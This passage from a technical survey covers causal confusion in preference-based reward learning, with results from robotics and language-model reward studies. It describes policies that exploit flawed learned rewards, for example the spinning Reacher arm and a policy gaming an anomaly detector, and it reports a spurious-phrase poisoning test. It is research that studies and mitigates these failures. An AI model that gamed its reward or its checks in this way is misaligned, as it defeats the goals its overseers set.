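The comparison also leaves out Stack and Series, the tasks on which CBM had helped most. Many of the irrelevant variables in those tasks belong to real objects in the scene, while nearly all of those in the 12 control tasks are artificial additions. None of the added distractors is a near-copy of a relevant variable, and none predicts the reward because of how the data was collected.

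A fixed gate also treats the same variables as irrelevant at every step. In Jong and Stone's taxi problem, the destination matters only once the passenger is in the taxi, so the destination's gate would have to stay open throughout. For the same reason, a fixed gate on each pixel wouldn't suit camera images.

These agents have no reward model. They learn from the environment's actual rewards, and the gates affect only the actor and the critic. The 12-task results show that an agent can learn a useful abstraction without a causal graph, but they don't measure whether a gate would make predicted rewards more accurate.

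## Rewards learned from preferences: Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching

Most policies in the experiments so far learned from rewards that the environment supplied. When developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons, the policy learns only from the model's predictions. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on up to 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour. The models picked the better behaviour in more than 92% of test pairs, yet robots trained on them failed far more often than robots trained on the true reward. The study appeared at a conference in 2023 as *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Reward misidentification means a learned reward fits the comparisons but leads to the wrong behaviour.

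### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a task, and R̂(τ) is its total predicted reward. Researchers call the earlier formula for choosing between two clips the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the reward model's weights θ to maximise the product of the formula's probabilities over all the recorded choices:

L(θ) = ∏ exp(R̂(τⱼ)) / (exp(R̂(τᵢ)) + exp(R̂(τⱼ)))

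where τⱼ is the preferred trajectory in each pair.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, draw a spurious correlation as a causal diagram, in which z₁ affects the reward and a nuisance variable z₂ only accompanies z₁. As in policy confounding, the link often comes from the policy that produced the trajectory:

policy → z₁ → reward → choice

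policy → z₂

For example, a skilled policy gets the cup onto the tray and also moves the gripper smoothly. Smoothness then predicts which trajectory people choose, even if nobody cares about it.

### High accuracy, failed tasks

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model all the inputs needed to compute the true reward.

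An expert policy generated the trajectories, with the share of random actions varying from none to all in six steps. A program then labelled each pair of trajectories by comparing their true rewards. The reward model was fitted to these labels, and a policy was trained on its predictions for a million steps. The table shows results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
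|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from errors in the learned rewards rather than poor policy training, because the failed policies earned high predicted rewards. In Reacher, the total predicted reward was 45.0 for the failed policy and 3.4 for the successful one. The totals were 277 and 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching.

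More data helped Feeding more than Reacher. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate rose from 6% to 44% and then 60% on Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% on Reacher. Reacher's true return was worst with the most data.

The 52,326 comparisons also contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. They are all the possible pairs of 324 trajectories, and the labels have no errors, so a sorting algorithm could work out every label from fewer than 2,300 comparisons. If the trajectories are spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, 84% of the pairs compare different levels. A model could probably get most of those pairs right just by detecting random movement.

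### How the Reacher arm ended up spinning

Reacher's true reward depends on the distance between the fingertip and the target, with a penalty for the force at the joints. Five of the reward model's 13 inputs describe these quantities. The other eight are the target's coordinates, the speeds of the two joints, and the sines and cosines of their angles.

High joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model learned a small positive weight for speed. At ordinary speeds, this weight hardly changed a trajectory's total reward, and the model still ranked almost every test pair correctly. But the policy controlled the arm's speed and could exploit the weight. It folded the arm and spun it far faster than in any training trajectory. The reward model correctly ranked a folded, still arm below one that reached the target, but it ranked the folded, spinning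 arm above both.

Tien and colleagues then removed the eight unnecessary inputs from the reward model step by step. The policy's performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed, and removing all eight improved it greatly. Test accuracy rose only slightly. Few tests of abstraction change the reward model's own input, as this experiment does.

Only some kinds of abstraction would have prevented the spinning. Tien and colleagues call joint speed a distractor because the reward doesn't depend on it directly. But speed determines where the fingertip goes next, so it is a causal ancestor of the reward, like the velocities in CartPole. A bisimulation would keep speed, and so would Causal Dynamics Learning, because the arm controls it. Causal Bisimulation Modeling first lists the variables the reward depends on directly, then adds their causal ancestors. The initial list should leave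 speed out.

### When removing inputs does not help

In Feeding, the true reward does depend on the misleading variable, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Call this position d, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows. Successful runs always approach from the front, where d and |d| are the same, so a model that uses −d as the reward fits them as well as one that uses −|d|. But when the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 and −d is +10. The trained robot pushed the spoon into the face and even behind the head.

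Removing the unnecessary inputs didn't help here, because the model needs d. This is the stopped-clock problem again, except that the training data lack half of d's range instead of all but one value. Trajectories in which the spoon goes too far would show the difference between d and |d|. The larger datasets may have helped because random movements produced a few such trajectories. A developer who knew about the problem could also give the model |d| as an input.

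Removing an input that the true reward depends on can make the robot fail. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the Feeding reward model, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but spilled the food. The reward model also put more weight on one of the joint angles, which has no effect on the true reward, much as a reward model without the lamp would come to rely on the clock. The paper doesn't explain why the 97% is so much higher than the 60% in the main experiment.

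A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, because it can carry the spoon well without that information. Judging the result requires observing the food, so an abstraction that works for the policy can omit information the reward model needs.

Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching even when the model had all the relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The inputs included the tool's current and previous positions and forces. A larger model, more data and error-free labels didn't help. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input, "scratched", that indicates whether a valid scratch has just happened. Without it, each input's effect on the predicted reward stayed nearly constant throughout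 a run, so the model had apparently learned something close to a weighted sum of its inputs, which can't express this rule. The added input solves most of the problem for the model, but someone has to know the rule to compute it.

### Why test accuracy gave no warning

The test pairs came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training pairs, but the trained policies visited very different states. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. When a simulated person mislabelled about 3% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed high but the policies became much worse, and adding more data with such errors made them even worse.

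Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards, where 0 means they are equivalent. On states in the reward model's training data, the Feeding model trained with labelling errors was closer to the true reward than the one trained without them (0.136 versus 0.165). On states that policies visited during their training, it was further away (0.164 versus 0.130). Increasing the size of the Reacher model also brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the reward model's training data, but further from it on the states that policies visited.

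The problem isn't universal. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated figure has to run, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward no longer scored the policy trained on it clearly higher than the successful policy.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies without success. They penalised the policy for visiting states unlike the training data, using a second network to recognise such states, but the policy learned to exploit that network too. They also ran 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons from the policy's own behaviour and updating both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed low, but the policy still performed poorly.

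Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found a similar failure with real human labels. Their planner generates 256 variations on the actions of a policy that imitates successful demonstrations, scores them with the reward model, and averages them, with an adjustable weighting towards the highest scores. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated robot opening a drawer, without knowing the true rewards. The reward model trained on these comparisons was 97% accurate on held-out pairs. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the planner favoured high scores slightly, but in none of 20 when it favoured them strongly. With the true reward, the drawer opened every time, even under the strong weighting.

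Held-out pairs contain clearly different clips, while the planner has to choose between slight variations on one plan. A drawer model trained on 500 simulated comparisons got 88% of held-out pairs right, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The human labels lacked the close comparisons that the planner needed, because the labeller had called 55 of the 300 pairs ties. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened when they used only the clear pairs, also in their true order. The experiment shows why high test accuracy can't rule out a harmful dependence on irrelevant inputs, although it doesn't isolate the effect of those inputs.

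Using the planner's own behaviour for half of the 500 simulated comparisons raised the average return under strong search from 504 to 834. This may have worked better than it did for Tien and colleagues because the planner stays close to the imitating policy, while a policy that keeps learning can find new errors in the reward model after every round.

Other results are mixed on whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that, averaged over 12 tasks, marked differences in how well reward models predicted preferences had little effect on the policies trained on them. More accurate reward models did lead to better policies in the control experiments of *ResponseRank* (2025), which also learns how strongly people prefer one option. The same was true on two simulated manipulation tasks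 in *Robometer* (2026), which presents a general reward model for robots. Part of Robometer's improvement came from adding failed trajectories to the training data, which may have improved its predictions on the states a learning policy visits as well as on the test data.

### Reward confusion in stored trajectories

A developer who can't collect new behaviour has to work with stored trajectories. Chen and colleagues studied this offline setting with Confusing Minigrid, a set of six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. Successful trajectories usually end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, although stopping anywhere would calm it. In the other three tasks, the misleading cue is position or colour. For example, the key the agent has to fetch is usually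 yellow in training but can be any colour in the test. To imitate settings where failures have serious consequences, Chen and colleagues limited trajectories with low returns to at most 10% of the stored data.

IMPEC uses a reward model with a probability distribution over its weights, which provides an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The method selects the stored trajectory whose rank would reduce this uncertainty most. A person then makes comparisons until the trajectory's place in a sorted list is known. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, so each placement also provides comparisons that the person didn't have to make.

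IMPEC and an ordinary method received the same number of answers. The table shows the average true return of the resulting policies with standard deviations over five runs. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the methods were equally good.

| Task | Ordinary method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, with water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
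| Lava, with water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves in the test | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

IMPEC's averages are better, but only one difference is significant at the 5% level. The ordinary method's standard deviations are large because the model learned the wrong goal in some runs. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method failed six times (p = 0.08).

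With 1,500 answers, five times as many as IMPEC used, the ordinary method also solved the problem and was about as consistent as IMPEC. The correlations in these tasks were imperfect, so the data contained some counterexamples, and IMPEC's advantage was needing fewer answers to learn from them. But a wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place, which would make many of the derived comparisons wrong too. Chen and colleagues kept labelling noise low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it.

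### Replications from 2025 and 2026

When a correlation is perfect, the training data contain no counterexamples. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied this case with a simulated arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour. They trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry method, using either a list of variables or images as input, then swapped the colours and measured the accuracy of the reward model itself.

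| Task | Variables, same colours | Variables, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a model with 5% accuracy has learned to follow the colour almost every time. Accuracy dropped more with images in every task, perhaps because colour is easier to extract from pixels than size. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task improved the two comparison methods tested only slightly, since every new pair contained the same correlation. Accuracy improved more when the model also received a reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger".

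The same thing can happen with text. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. If the other four were always fruit in training, it could succeed by choosing whatever wasn't a fruit. On other categories, such models often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

Even an imperfect correlation can have a lasting effect. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simple preference model can depend on an irrelevant feature, such as the length of an answer, even with unlimited data. The feature may be more common in preferred answers, or it may correlate with a feature that matters and take over some of that feature's predictive power. The dependence can persist because people's choices needn't follow the model's formula exactly. If they did, unlimited data would bring the irrelevant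 feature's weight to zero, unless the two features were exact copies.

Moya and colleagues reduce this dependence by adding ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features. The ties in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment had the opposite effect because they hid small but real differences. Labelling a pair as a tie teaches the model to ignore whatever differs between the two options, which helps only if the difference is irrelevant.

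Reward models for real robots make related errors. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human rankings of robot videos. The models ordered 72% to 77% of video pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks but only 52% to 62% on tasks with tools, and they gave high rewards to collisions and spills. Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to the lack of failures in the training data.

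Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used the Robometer reward model to train policies to open the middle one of several drawers. The upper drawer is a controllable distractor, like the tea towel. Robometer scored a success above a failure in 85% of random pairs, but in only 54% of pairs where the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with the simulator's own task-completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

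In tests on a physical robot, the share of wrong-drawer failures was 8% before this training, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on the completion signal. The success rate also rose from 11% to 18% after training on Robometer, so a developer who checked only the success rate and the model's overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

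## Telling a reward model which variables to ignore

If the larger cube is red in every training pair, more pairs of the same kind can't show whether people choose by size or by colour. A person can supply the missing information by stating what matters, as in "stay away from the laptop", or by changing the scene so that the larger cube isn't always red.

### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions to tell a reward model which variables to ignore. "IRL" stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means learning a reward from demonstrations. In the paper's test scene, a robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table that has a laptop on it and a person standing beside it. A path that curves around the laptop may also bring the mug closer to the person, so one demonstration can fit several rewards.

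The state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the laptop and the person, and one for the height of the table. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and returns a mask that marks each one as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask marks the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and the other 13 numbers as irrelevant.

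The reward model receives the instruction ℓ along with the state s, so one model can serve many preferences. The main loss, L_IRL, assumes that people choose a trajectory τ with a probability proportional to exp(R̂(τ | ℓ)), and makes the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible. A second loss penalises the model for responding to the masked numbers:

L_mask = E[ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |R̂(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − R̂(s | ℓ)| ]

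Here mⱼ is the mask's value for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added only to number j. The sums run over the states in a demonstration and the 19 numbers, and E is the average over demonstrations. Training minimises L_IRL + λ·L_mask, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This invariance loss adds information missing from the training data in two of the earlier examples. If every training clock had stopped at three, the loss would create states with slightly later times and require the same reward for them. For the two lamps wired together, a mask that excluded the second lamp would penalise only that lamp's weight, giving weights of 1 and 0 instead of the roughly one half each that ridge regression gives.

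### What happens when the mask is wrong

A simpler option is explicit masking, which sets the excluded inputs to zero, as Causal Bisimulation Modeling does for its policy. The reward model then can't use a masked variable, even if the language model excluded it by mistake.

A wrong mask does less harm with the invariance loss. In a linear reward model, adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to an input changes the prediction by half the size of the input's weight on average. Suppose the model is fitted by squared error to independent inputs with variance 1, and λ is 1. A wrongly masked input with a true weight of 1 would keep a weight of 0.75, while one with a true weight of 0.2 would drop to 0. A mistake in the mask therefore weakens strong effects and removes weak ones. More data wouldn't change this unless λ were reduced.

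The simulated experiments used preferences about five features: whether the mug was upright, and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature could count positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained on 40 of them, then briefly fine-tuned on 30 others. They tested the reward model directly by measuring how often it gave the higher reward to the better of two new trajectories, with the objects in new places.

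Masked IRL was up to 15% more accurate than LC-RL, the same kind of model trained without a mask. To match Masked IRL's accuracy, LC-RL needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average, and explicit masking needed up to 33% more. Most of the reduction in demonstrations therefore came from knowing which variables mattered rather than from how the model used that knowledge.

The choice of method mattered more when the masks came from GPT-4o instead of the true preferences. With GPT-4o's masks, explicit masking performed poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while Masked IRL still outperformed LC-RL. The paper attributes the poor performance to the removal of variables the reward depended on. As in the regression example, removing relevant inputs hurts performance more as data accumulate.

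### Ambiguous instructions

People often leave out part of an instruction. They might say "stay away" without naming an object, or "table" without saying whether to approach it or avoid it. Masked IRL uses a second language model, GPT-5, to compare the instruction with the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. If the shortest path would pass over the laptop and the demonstration bends away from it, "stay away" probably refers to the laptop. If several readings fit, GPT-5 returns them all, and each becomes a training example.

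The researchers tested this with six simple preferences, each to approach or avoid the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The results table shows the precision and recall of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of variables marked relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant variables that the mask kept.

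| Instruction used for the mask | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification mostly removed irrelevant variables, but it also removed a few relevant ones. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions was 21.4% more accurate than LC-RL with ambiguous ones. This comparison somewhat favours Masked IRL, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

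The last row also complicates the explanation for explicit masking's failure. When the instructions were clear, the masks never excluded a relevant variable, so explicit masking should not have hurt performance. But each of these instructions concerned only one feature, while those in the main experiment concerned up to five, and GPT-4o may have made more harmful mistakes there.

The idea of comparing a demonstration with another path comes from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a reward that lacks an important feature and finds the best path under it. A language model compares this path with the demonstration, names the missing feature and writes code to compute it. The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated arm with 97 state variables, and after training they moved the object that mattered.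 On a scale from the worst trajectory (0) to the best (1), ALGAE averaged 0.70 over four preferences. A reward learned from the full state averaged 0.36, no better than choosing a trajectory at random.

### Tests on a physical arm

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a physical robot arm, which two experts guided by hand according to 50 assigned preferences. They tested the reward models, without fine-tuning, on preferences that were not in the training data.

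For each preference, the evaluation used the learned reward to select one trajectory from a fixed set. Regret is the difference in true reward between that trajectory and the best one in the set. Compared with LC-RL, Masked IRL reduced regret by 59.4% with correct masks and by 44.8% with masks from GPT-4o. Selecting from a fixed set leaves little room to exploit flaws in the reward, so this test couldn't have revealed a problem like the spinning arm in Reacher.

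The researchers also added random noise to the irrelevant variables and measured how much the predicted reward varied. Few experiments in this field test a reward model's dependence on irrelevant inputs so directly. Masked IRL's predictions varied less than those of LC-RL and explicit masking. The advantage over LC-RL is unsurprising, since the noise resembled the changes that the invariance loss had trained the model to ignore. The paper doesn't explain the advantage over explicit masking, which is harder to understand because an input that is always set to zero can't affect the prediction.

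### Reasons attached to comparisons

A reason can serve the same purpose when people compare trajectories. ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested on the coloured cubes, uses a language model to convert a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space of trajectory representations. It then splits the predicted reward of a trajectory into a part that comes from this direction and a remainder. One loss requires the first part to explain the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, another loss requires both trajectories to have the same remainder:

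(R̂_rest(A) − R̂_rest(B))²

The remainder can still contain information about the task, such as whether the robot should push or lift, but it can't account for the choice.

Within a single task, the model could satisfy both losses by representing colour along the "larger" direction. Using the same reason in several tasks helps prevent this. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two, so only size fits the reason in all four.

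Training one model on all four tasks helps even without reasons. With images as input and the colours swapped, separate models trained on one task each averaged 32% accuracy over the four tasks, while a single model trained on all four averaged 71%. Adding reasons raised this to 98.5%. With a list of variables as input, reasons raised the average only from 86% to 88%.

In a setting with two tasks, accuracy on Pick with swapped colours was 82% when every comparison came with a reason, 78% when only a quarter did, and 54% with the ordinary method. A program supplied all the reasons, so these results don't show how well the method handles vague or mistaken ones.

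*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) also uses what people leave out. If somebody chooses between two mushrooms and mentions only colour, the method assumes that the other features don't matter. It then swaps those features between the mushrooms and keeps the person's choice as the label. If the mushrooms have six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can produce up to 31 extra pairs without another question. The benefit was largest when few features mattered. In a study with 36 participants, people who described the important features did not take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons, though with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a small difference.

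### Moving the object instead of the robot

People often correct a robot by pushing its arm. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, the push also moves it away from whatever is next to the laptop, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the correction.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person moves the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual copy of the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion hasn't changed, the correction must concern the object that moved.

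Suppose the robot's hand is directly above the laptop, and a cup stands 10 centimetres to the right. Pushing the hand 50 centimetres to the left increases its horizontal distance to the laptop from 0 to 50 centimetres and its distance to the cup from 10 to 60. Both distances grow by the same amount, so either could explain the push. If the person instead moves the laptop 50 centimetres to the left, the hand's distance to the laptop grows to 50 centimetres while its distance to the cup stays at 10.

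The FERRET system learns one feature at a time, such as closeness to a laptop, as a number between 0 and 1. A person gives examples called traces, each of which runs from a situation where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. A loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula makes the predicted value fall along each trace.

Ngui and colleagues compared three kinds of model:

- FERL, an earlier method, receives the state of the robot and the positions of the objects.
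- The relational model receives each object's position relative to the hand, along with its type and properties. It scores every object with the same network.
- The graph models, in two versions, learn how the hand and the objects relate to each other.

In the ambiguous scenario, a cup stands next to the laptop, but the robot has to avoid only the laptop. With traces made by moving the robot, every model failed, predicting high values around the original positions of both objects even though the laptop was somewhere else in the test. When the traces were made by moving the laptop instead, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph models marked too wide an area, and FERL didn't connect the feature to the laptop at all.

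The new data alone were therefore not enough. In the relational model, moving the laptop left changes the laptop's input in the same way as moving the hand right, so the model can use both kinds of trace. FERL has to learn this relationship from a few examples.

The relational model did not do better on every task. In one task, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The graph models had almost no error when the cup was closed, and Ngui and colleagues suggest that these models may be better at learning such conditions.

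Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the system. They measured the accuracy of the learned features but did not train a robot on them. Pushing the robot in several differently arranged scenes could also separate the cup from the laptop, but an edit does so in one scene.

### A learned separation in language models

A reward model for text can also learn from its data which properties of an answer to ignore. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which splits the representation of a question and answer into causal and non-causal parts and predicts the reward from the causal part alone. As in Task Informed Abstractions, an adversarial loss removes information about the reward from the non-causal part. On mathematics problems from unfamiliar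 datasets, CausalRM chose the better answer in 85.6% of pairs and a standard reward model in 83.0%. In another test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. This lowered the standard model's accuracy on familiar dialogue data by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. The adversarial loss can't explain this difference by itself, because it pushes anything that predicts the choice, including the phrase, into the causal part. Limits on how much information each part can hold seem to have mattered more. Removing them lowered CausalRM's accuracy in this test from 70.6% to 46.0%, while removing the adversarial loss lowered it only to 67.3%.

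### What each method requires

CausalRM needs no list of irrelevant features, but its training data must contain counterexamples. In the test with the added phrase, about 4% of training pairs had the phrase only in the rejected answer. If the larger cube is always red, the data has no counterexamples. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered under certain conditions, including enough variation in the irrelevant features across environments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two using preferences alone, by building the reward from a small number of non-negative factors.

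Masked IRL can work without counterexamples, but it needs a state made of named variables and a correct description of them. For instance, its prompt specifies which way the hand's axes point so that GPT-4o can work out which rotation numbers show whether the mug is upright. Individual pixels have no such descriptions. In the cup kitchen, the instruction might be "put the cup on the tray when somebody wants it". If the description lists only "lamp", without explaining what the light means, the language model could easily mark the lamp as irrelevant. Peng, Li and colleagues note a related limit for ALGAE, which works only when the language model's priors match what the user wants.

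Edits can teach a preference that no language model would predict, because the person demonstrates it. They require somebody who knows which object matters and can move it, and a system that can replay the robot's motion. In FERRET, the objects' types and properties were also specified by hand.

For text, a language model can supply some of this knowledge. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) uses one to list the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and to write versions that are better or worse in one of them. It also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the label trains the reward model to ignore the differences between them without anyone having to list those differences. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard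 test for reward models, by up to 5.4%.

When developers know which attribute is irrelevant, they can vary it directly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) varies demographic details in prompts. Standard reinforcement learning amplified the language model's bias, partly because the reward model's scores depended on those details. Training that compared responses to two versions of a prompt, with different demographic details, reduced the bias while keeping most of the gain in helpfulness.

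A correct mask would probably have prevented the spinning in Reacher, since an instruction to touch the target gives no reason to keep joint speed as an input. A mask wouldn't have helped in Feeding, where the model needs the misleading variable, but an edit might. If the person moved the virtual head forward until the spoon was behind the mouth and marked the result as worse, the data would include the missing half of that variable's range.
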